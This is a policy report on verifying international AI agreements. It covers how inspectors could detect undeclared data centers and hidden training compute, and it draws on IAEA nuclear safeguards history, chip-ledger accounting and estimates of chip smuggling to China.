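# Detecting Undeclared Data Centers and Clandestine AI Training Programs

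## What the completeness problem is

An international agreement that limits AI training needs a way to check that its members comply. Most proposals start by having each state list its large data centers and report what it runs in them, and inspectors then check the list. But a state could declare ten data centers, open all ten to inspection, report every training run in them truthfully, and still break the agreement by running an undeclared eleventh.

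This declaration is correct but incomplete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An inspector checking correctness can start from the declared address and number of chips. To check completeness, the inspector has to look for a facility whose location, size and existence are unknown, and a search that finds nothing may mean that there was nothing to find or that the search was poor.

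The term "undeclared" comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) calls a facility undeclared if a state had a duty to notify the agency of it and did not. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the agency's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The corresponding term for AI is "hidden compute", meaning AI computing capacity, or a use of it, that a state had to declare and did not.

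The public record is incomplete even where nobody is hiding anything. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 500 large AI systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches, which they estimate covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Presumably most of the missing systems belong to companies that had no reason to publicize them. A duty to declare would reveal many of these, but an inspector who relied on open sources alone would start out unaware of most of the world's capacity.

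No agreement with this kind of verification is in force. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). On November 19, their leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, although the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

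*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that it would take about five years of serious effort to give inspectors the technical means to verify rules on data-center computation.

### Training, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good values of those weights. The computer takes a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and has the model predict what comes next. It measures how wrong the predictions were, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Then it repeats the process with the next batch. Later stages of training often reward the model for solving problems instead of predicting text, but the underlying arithmetic is the same.

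AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that developers use specialized AI chips instead of ordinary processors because there is an enormous amount of that arithmetic and most of it can run in parallel. A single top-end chip of 2023 would need almost 25,000 years to complete the hypothetical training run worked out below, so developers connect tens of thousands of chips with fast network links that let them pool their results as they go. Each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws more than a kilowatt, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the building must remove. An inspector's chances of finding an undeclared data center depend largely on these physical demands.

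A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which relates to total FLOP as speed does to distance. The two are often confused because their names are so similar.

Because states and companies own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and low-precision format, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, is about 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's newer GB200 is 2.53. The unit is good enough for counting what a state owns, but it measures theoretical speed and ignores memory and networking, so two stocks with the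 same H100e total will not necessarily train a model equally fast.

### Four claims to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, break the inspector's job into four subgoals. Each one is a claim to verify:

- **1.A:** The declared uses are accurate. The state really did the training, or other work, that it reported.
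- **1.B:** The declared uses obey the rules. A model that needed a safety test, for example, had one.
- **2.A:** The declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** The state has no large undeclared clusters, whether at a separate site, inside a known data center or as a scattered collection of chips under one owner's control.

Subgoals 2.A and 2.B make up the completeness problem. The undeclared eleventh data center falls under 2.B. If the state runs an unreported training job in one of the ten declared data centers, that is a failure under 2.A, and searching for undeclared sites will not detect it. Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from that of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, which also distinguishes undeclared processing at declared facilities from undeclared activities in the state as a whole.

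If all four claims hold, then no large-scale computing anywhere in the state breaks the rules. Completeness is pressing because a state that wants to cheat needs only one undetected violation, and will choose the kind least likely to be caught. The detection rate of the whole regime is therefore roughly that of its weakest subgoal. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report, a broken rule or an unreported use of a known cluster 90% of the time, but an unknown cluster only 30% of the time. The cheating state would build the unknown cluster, so the regime's real detection rate would be 30%.

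The weakest-link rule is an approximation, because a state could also commit violations under several subgoals, each too small to count alone, that together add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the amount that counts as large overall.

Their scheme defines "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They acknowledge that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. They count chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little physical space.

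### The reference cluster

How hard a hidden site is to find depends on its size, so this report uses a reference cluster, a hypothetical hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 90 days.

Its output follows in three steps. An H100 doing the 16-bit arithmetic common in training has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly half its 8-bit speed, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of 10²⁰. Real training runs never reach the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assuming 40 percent utilization leaves 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

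100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 40 percent is an assumption. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30 percent and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent. It would double if the operator trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. A site one third as large would reach the same total in nine months. It would be harder to spot on any given day, but inspectors would have three times as long to spot it.

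This is a large run by the standards of late 2026, but not the largest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train, about three times as many, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The reference cluster would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and a site with 32,000 H100-equivalents would take 90 days.

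On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) took the disclosure as very bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Either way, the amount of hidden compute that would matter changes over time, and the reference cluster is a unit of comparison that doesn't mark where danger begins.

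The power draw is the site's most conspicuous feature. Epoch AI puts an H100 at 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and at 1,453 watts once networking and other computing equipment are included. For 100,000 chips, that makes 128 to 145 megawatts (MW). Colossus, the system that the AI developer xAI ran with 200,000 H100s and similar chips, needed about 300 MW according to Pilz and colleagues, or 150 MW per 100,000 chips. A fair working range is thus 130 to 150 MW, about what 125,000 American households use. Cooling can raise the total further, and Epoch AI allows for a whole facility to draw between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much as its computing equipment.

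Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion, and halving that gives about $3.5 billion for the reference cluster, not including the building and the power supply. Renting would cost far less. The run takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost around $420 million at $1.95 per hour, Epoch AI's median estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. A state that needs the capacity only once therefore has an obvious reason to rent it.

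Newer chips lower these figures. With GB200s, the operator needs about 39,500 chips instead of 100,000, and at 2,090 watts each they draw about 83 MW. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 per year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues, the power a site needs for a fixed amount of computing, and with it the signal inspectors have to detect, will fall by about a quarter every year. Meanwhile, the background of legitimate data centers keeps growing. The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt (Epoch AI, 2026), about seven times the reference cluster's draw.

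The reference cluster's 100,000 H100-equivalents are less than 1 percent of cumulative global AI chip capacity, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million. An inspectorate that accounted for 99 percent of all chips could therefore still miss the whole cluster. Present estimates are much less accurate than that. Although OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing uses, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the company's capacity at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a range wide enough to contain nine reference clusters. Inspectors with access could do much better by counting chips directly, but only for the chips that someone shows them.

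### Routes and evidence

A state could hide computing on this scale in several ways, and each leaves different traces. Inspectors call these traces indicators, meaning observations that are more likely if hidden compute exists than if it does not. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes ten methods for collecting indicators and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need its consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips require rules on how manufacturers design them.

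| Route | Subgoal | Evidence that could expose it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, older or consumer chips outside the official count | 2.B | Customs and sales records, payments, chip location checks | Homemade chips and old stock leave few trade records |
| Clusters abroad, through cloud rental or shell companies | 2.A or 2.B | Cloud providers' customer records, large payments, tracing of beneficial owners (whoever ultimately controls a company) | The host state may not be a party to the agreement |
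| Undeclared training inside a declared data center | 2.A | Inspections, power sensors, network monitors, accounts of chip-hours | Much of the monitoring hardware still needs development |
| Training spread over many small sites | 2.B | Chip tracking, data traffic between sites | Each site may fall below the threshold |
| Underground, military, underwater or disguised sites | 2.B | Satellite and thermal images, grid data, purchases of cooling, power and network equipment | Ordinary industry also uses power and gives off heat |

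Two kinds of evidence could go in every row. The first is reports from people who know about a large project. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices the state needs and how loyal they are. The second is the finished model, since a capable system with no declared training run behind it needs explaining. That only helps if outsiders see the model, and a state that trained one in secret may well keep it for its own use.

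The inspectorate also has to decide whether to focus on tracking chips or searching for secret data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put most of the effort into tracking chips. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one, whereas the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. This argument is strong for chips that have not yet left the factory but weaker for those already sold, because tracking has to begin with a chip whose location is known. Inspectors would still have to search for any chip that dropped out of the records before tracking began.

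## How nuclear inspectors learned to look for undeclared sites

The IAEA has been looking for undeclared nuclear sites since 1991, and its record is the closest thing to a test of whether inspectors can solve a completeness problem. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and the agency checks that none of it goes into weapons.

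In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that people who write about AI often confuse the IAEA's kind of verification, which examines activity inside a state, with arms control, in which rival states check each other's weapons against an agreed limit. Searching for a hidden data center is more like the IAEA's work, although the parties to an AI agreement would probably be rivals too.

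### Accounting for declared material

Before 1991, the IAEA worked much like a bank auditor. A state listed how much uranium and plutonium each facility held, and inspectors counted the items, weighed them, took samples and compared the results with the state's records. They left seals and cameras so they would not have to recount everything at the next visit. As Baker explains, the agency tracks these two materials because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. They are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

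The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives figures for how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how soon inspectors should notice it. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection time is the longest the agency wants to go without discovering a diversion, which is the removal of material from its declared use.

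| Material | Significant quantity | Detection-time goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235, the isotope that bombs need) | 25 kg of U-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% U-235) | 75 kg of U-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium (0.7% U-235) | 10 tonnes | One year |

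The detection times are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. This takes days or weeks for separated plutonium and much longer for natural uranium, which has to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor first.

An AI agreement would need a similar pair of numbers, one for the quantity of compute and one for the detection time. The reference cluster finishes its run in 90 days, so a detection time of one year would be useless, and with three months inspectors might learn of the run on the day it ended. The quantity is harder to set because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970.

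### What Iraq hid

Iraq had a safeguards agreement from 1972, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research center, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel of the research reactors and found it all there. Elsewhere at the center, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors did not visit.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. Large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and because U-235 atoms are slightly lighter than the others, they follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so few analysts expected to see it again. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and started a second at Ash Sharqat, but declared neither.

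Iraq also cheated inside its declared buildings. Staff irradiated undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium from it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a bomb from the inspected reactor fuel, relying on the months between inspections. Iraq was therefore using both routes that make up the completeness problem for AI: undeclared sites and undeclared uses of declared sites.

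The program came to light only because of a war. National intelligence agencies had also missed most of it. When the bombing began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later identified more than twenty, which they could do because the ceasefire terms let them go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991, following an intelligence tip, a team photographed trucks carrying separation equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Baker concludes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this persuaded governments to strengthen the system.

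### The reforms as working parts

The IAEA's legal mandate already covered all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, but the agency lacked information about undeclared sites and a practical way to get into them. In 1993 it started Programme 93+2, so named because the agency gave itself two years to design a stronger system. The programme separated the measures that existing agreements permitted from those that needed new legal powers.

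The IAEA's original rule normally required a state to submit a new facility's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the state could dig the halls and install the machines before telling the agency. In 1992, just before Programme 93+2, the IAEA's board changed the rule, known as Code 3.1, so that the duty begins with the decision to build. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice. If the duty to declare a data center began only when the chips were switched on, a half-finished building that inspectors spotted in satellite images would not be evidence of a violation.

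In **environmental sampling**, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall, a pipe or a ventilation grille, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Enrichment plants shed such particles even when their operators are careful, and each particle keeps the isotopic make-up of the material it came from. If an operator has declared enrichment to 5 percent and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60 percent, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

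A suspicious finding sometimes has an innocent explanation, or at least one that isn't the obvious one. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said they came from second-hand equipment. The IAEA took about two years to confirm that most of them had arrived on parts from Pakistan.

In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. A state that signs must declare, as well as its nuclear material, its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of such equipment, and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to visit elsewhere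 in the state to settle a question or an inconsistency, although states have disputed how far this applies to military sites.

Under the older agreements, the agency could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice the request amounted to an accusation. Baker notes that the Additional Protocol sets a much lower political bar for requesting access.

Baker argues that requiring longer declarations is useful even when a state is willing to cheat, because it forces the state to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, bought large amounts of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and told the IAEA that it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms. The shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed its secret reactor.

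In path analysis, IAEA analysts list the technically plausible ways a particular state could get from what it has to enough material for one weapon. One path might begin with spent fuel from a declared reactor and end in a secret plant that extracts the plutonium. Another might begin at an undeclared mine and need secret conversion and enrichment. For each step, the analysts estimate how long the state would need and what evidence the step would leave. The agency concentrates on the steps that would be quickest or that several paths share. The table of routes and evidence in the previous section is a first attempt to do the same for computing.

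**Evaluation of the state as a whole.** The IAEA used to judge each facility separately, which is how Tuwaitha could pass. It now compares everything it knows about a state, including declarations, sampling results, trade data, scientific papers, satellite images and tips from governments. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports figures that the agency presented in November. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It also kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, so the older work of watching declared material still takes much of its effort.

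These reforms came after a failure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) see this as the usual pattern, with detection improving in bursts after crises while the technologies that help a state hide improve more steadily. Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Because every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, an incomplete system for AI could still be worth building if its founders leave room to expand it.

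### Who found the hidden sites

North Korea was the first test after Iraq. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the declared plant at Yongbyon and dated them. Plutonium contains an isotope that decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago it was purified. The dates suggested several campaigns over about three years, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had admitted.

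The inspectors caught this false declaration themselves, using evidence from a site North Korea had opened to them, but American satellites found two undeclared waste sites that might have shown how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, announced the next month that it would leave the treaty, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

In August 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington about secret facilities at Natanz and Arak. This was the first time anyone had publicly named Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, although Western intelligence agencies probably knew of it already. Inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iran replied that it had missed no deadline because it was still under the 180-day rule. This was a workable defense for the building itself, but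 Iran had also secretly imported uranium and tested centrifuges with it, which no version of the rule allowed.

Israeli intelligence found the reactor in Syria, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, by which time Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The Assad government maintained that the site was a conventional military base. In 2011 the agency could conclude only that it was "very likely" a reactor, as The Jerusalem Post recounts.

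The case then made little progress until Assad fell in 2024. Samples that inspectors took that year at a related location contained processed uranium particles, some consistent with converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). The particles were probably more than fifteen years old. In July 2026 the new government reported a site that the inspectors had not known about, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. The site held most of the reactor's fuel. The agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in all, and its board closed the file on September 9, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The uranium amounted to more than seven significant quantities and stayed hidden for over eighteen years after the United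 States briefed the agency on the reactor it was meant for.

Intelligence agencies also discovered Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain. American, British and French agencies had followed its construction for several years. Iran disclosed the plant to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, apparently because it had learned that the agencies knew about it, and the three governments made it public four days later.

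| Case | Who found it first | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors with wartime powers, helped by intelligence | Identified most of the sites |
| North Korea's declaration, 1992 | Inspectors, though US satellites found the waste sites | Dated the plutonium samples |
| Natanz, 2002 | An opposition group in public, intelligence probably earlier | Confirmed what it was |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Found uranium particles, later verified the fuel |
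| Fordow, 2009 | US, British and French intelligence | Inspected it after Iran disclosed it |

Outside Iraq, where the ceasefire terms let them go anywhere, the inspectors found none of these sites on their own. They were good at confirming or disproving a suspicion once they could reach the right place. An AI inspectorate would presumably have the same strengths, so its relations with intelligence agencies are a central part of the design. Baker describes intelligence sharing in the nuclear case as voluntary, informal and inconsistent, and the seven-month delay over Syria shows the harm this can do.

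The table is a somewhat unfair test of the reformed system, because none of these states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. (Iran applied one provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, between the exposure of Natanz and that of Fordow.) Baker finds no known major failure in states with an Additional Protocol in force. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since at most a few of those states are known to have attempted a serious violation, and an undetected violation would not be counted.

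South Korea's case is a small piece of direct evidence. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

### The broader conclusion, and Iran in 2026

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state's nuclear material. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all of it remained in peaceful activities. Because this includes undeclared material, it is the closest the IAEA comes to certifying that a state's declarations are complete. It is not proof, since it rests on a thorough search that found nothing. The weaker conclusion covers only declared material.

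For 2025, 75 states hold the broader conclusion, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Another 63 have both agreements in force, but the agency is still evaluating them. The IAEA also reported 75 for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states. Almost three decades after the Additional Protocol, it can conclude that declarations are complete in about two-fifths of the states it inspects.

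A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material, even though they saw no sign of a proliferation concern.

When inspectors lose access to a country, they can lose track of its nuclear material, as happened in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By then Iran had accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency's June report to its board. That uranium contains about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within one month. By November 2026 it had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half, as four Western governments complained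 in a statement reported in Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

The IAEA has an estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile on the day the bombing began, and it had verified nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent before then. It inspects the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. In commercial satellite images, it has seen damage to buildings and regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. But it cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where that uranium is, or whether enrichment has stopped. The IAEA also says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activity, because Iran no longer applies the Additional Protocol.

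On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the declared plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A declaration under an AI agreement would therefore need to include coordinates, and inspectors would need to visit soon after receiving it.

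### How chips differ from uranium

The biggest difference is that computing leaves no isotopic trace. Inspectors could still learn something from dust in Syria many years after the bombing. But a chip used for 90 days on a forbidden training run is physically much the same as one used for 90 days to answer customers' questions, and if the operator erases the logs, inspectors cannot recover them by swabbing the building. They would have to catch the run in progress or reconstruct it from electricity bills, purchase records and interviews with people who worked there.

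AI chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to own uranium enriched to 60 percent, so a single unexplained particle of it justifies an inquiry. Companies buy AI chips by the million for civilian work, so finding a warehouse full of them does not by itself indicate a clandestine program. Inspectors would also have to establish who controls the chips and what they are being used for, which is harder and involves more commercially sensitive information.

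Chips can also be moved. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the reference cluster's 12,500 servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or around 80 truckloads. Moving them would be conspicuous and would require another building with the same power supply, but it could be done after inspectors had counted them. Uranium is even easier to move. Chips are probably more like centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, which are also factory-made, portable and hard to trace once they leave the workshop. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and can no longer say how many centrifuges the country has.

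The supply of chips, however, is much more concentrated. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and Iraq built its magnets largely with ordinary industrial equipment. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the high-speed memory they use. Inspectors with access to those firms' production records could estimate how many chips were made in a given year before visiting any data centers.

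## Smuggled, older and consumer chips outside the official count

Because so few companies make advanced AI chips, inspectors could look for hidden ones by subtraction. They would start with every chip ever made, take away those they had located and those that no longer work, and search for the rest:

chips made − chips located at known sites − chips retired or destroyed = chips unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". Chips should be easier to account for because each one is a separate object with a serial number, whereas nuclear material can get stuck in pipes. But nobody has compiled complete records of chips, and the remainder is a small difference between very large numbers.

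### The chip ledger

The best public figures for chips made are estimates of chips sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes Epoch AI's dataset of shipments by the major chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the numbers come from companies' earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and press reports. In spring 2026 the total was about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of these to Google's own chips, called TPUs, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval alone equals fourteen reference clusters. Factory records should remove most of this error, at least for future chips.

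Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the total, so an inspectorate could count most of the chips from five sets of accounts. It would still have to find out where the companies keep them. Bookkeeping mistakes are also easy to make on this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its analysts found in April 2026 that they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent.

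Coverage is much worse for China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese systems they can verify as a lower bound, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

Hardly anyone publishes figures on retired chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed count from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, leaves out burnt-out chips. If 2 percent of the world's stock had failed, that would be 400,000 H100 equivalents. An owner could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. Even real scrap can be useful. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned Nvidia chips. Inspectors would probably have to watch chips being destroyed before removing them from the count.

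Some chips are in trucks and warehouses on the day of the count. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If chips are installed a month after they ship, about 670,000 H100e from this one supplier are between the factory and the data center at any time.

| Term | Source of the figure | Likely error today |
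|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Sales estimates, or factory records if inspectors have access | Several percent, so 1 million H100e or more |
| Chips at known sites | Owners' accounts and inspections | Modest for large US companies, large for China |
| Chips retired or destroyed | Owners' own reports, where they exist | Unknown |

For a gap of 100,000 H100e to stand out, it should be at least twice the combined error of all three terms. That error should therefore be no more than about 50,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of 20 million. A 5 percent error in one term is twenty times too large.

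The ledger works better for a state with fewer chips. If China has about 2 million H100e on its territory, inspectors can tolerate an error of 2.5 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, where the tolerable error would be about 0.35 percent. The United States also wouldn't need to smuggle chips, because it could fill the reference cluster through ordinary domestic purchases, using less than 1 percent of the chips already in the country.

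### Chips from outside Nvidia's supply chain

A ledger based on sales by Nvidia and other American designers would miss the chips a state makes for itself. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers account for about 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Most of this is Huawei's, from about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 of the newer 910C (499,000 H100e). Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon together add 167,000 H100e. The smallest makers publish too little to be counted, and it is unclear whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed.

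Inspecting Chinese factories would not be enough to fix this. The think tank IFP reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies' AI efforts, sometimes in breach of US rules, and that Huawei stockpiled dies and high-speed memory before export controls took effect. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, before a packaging plant joins it to memory. The Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would use about 1.9 million dies, since each 910C contains two. Many of the remaining dies were presumably faulty or went into other companies' chips, but any good ones left over could be made into working chips later without appearing in a factory's current output. Inspectors would need to count dies and memory as well as finished chips.

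Forecasts of China's future chip production differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Epoch AI expects far less, forecasting that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The two estimates are compatible if memory is the bottleneck, in which case inspectors may learn more from tracking memory purchases than from counting wafers. They would also have to watch the supply of chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of it to China through a Korean subsidiary, according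 to Fortune (2026).

A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if 8-bit. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) inside China. A declaration under an agreement would have to list chips by model and number, because honest totals in FLOP per second for the same chips can differ by a factor of two depending on the precision used.

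### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling that evades these rules is the best available evidence of how many chips can drop out of the records despite a powerful government's efforts to prevent it. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden compute, though, since China could declare them under a future agreement.

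Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock, a third of China's stock, and more than six reference clusters. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

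Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of twelve cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which together involve about 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up almost 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers (about 141,000 H100e). In the other, Nvidia could not find 50,000 chips (about 111,000 H100e) when it audited the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

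Epoch AI then makes three corrections. First, it allows for chips that never reached China by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached the country, as did between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Second, it discounts the reports for inaccuracy, with a median of 80 percent. Third, it divides by the share of smuggling that has been detected, with a median of 25 percent.

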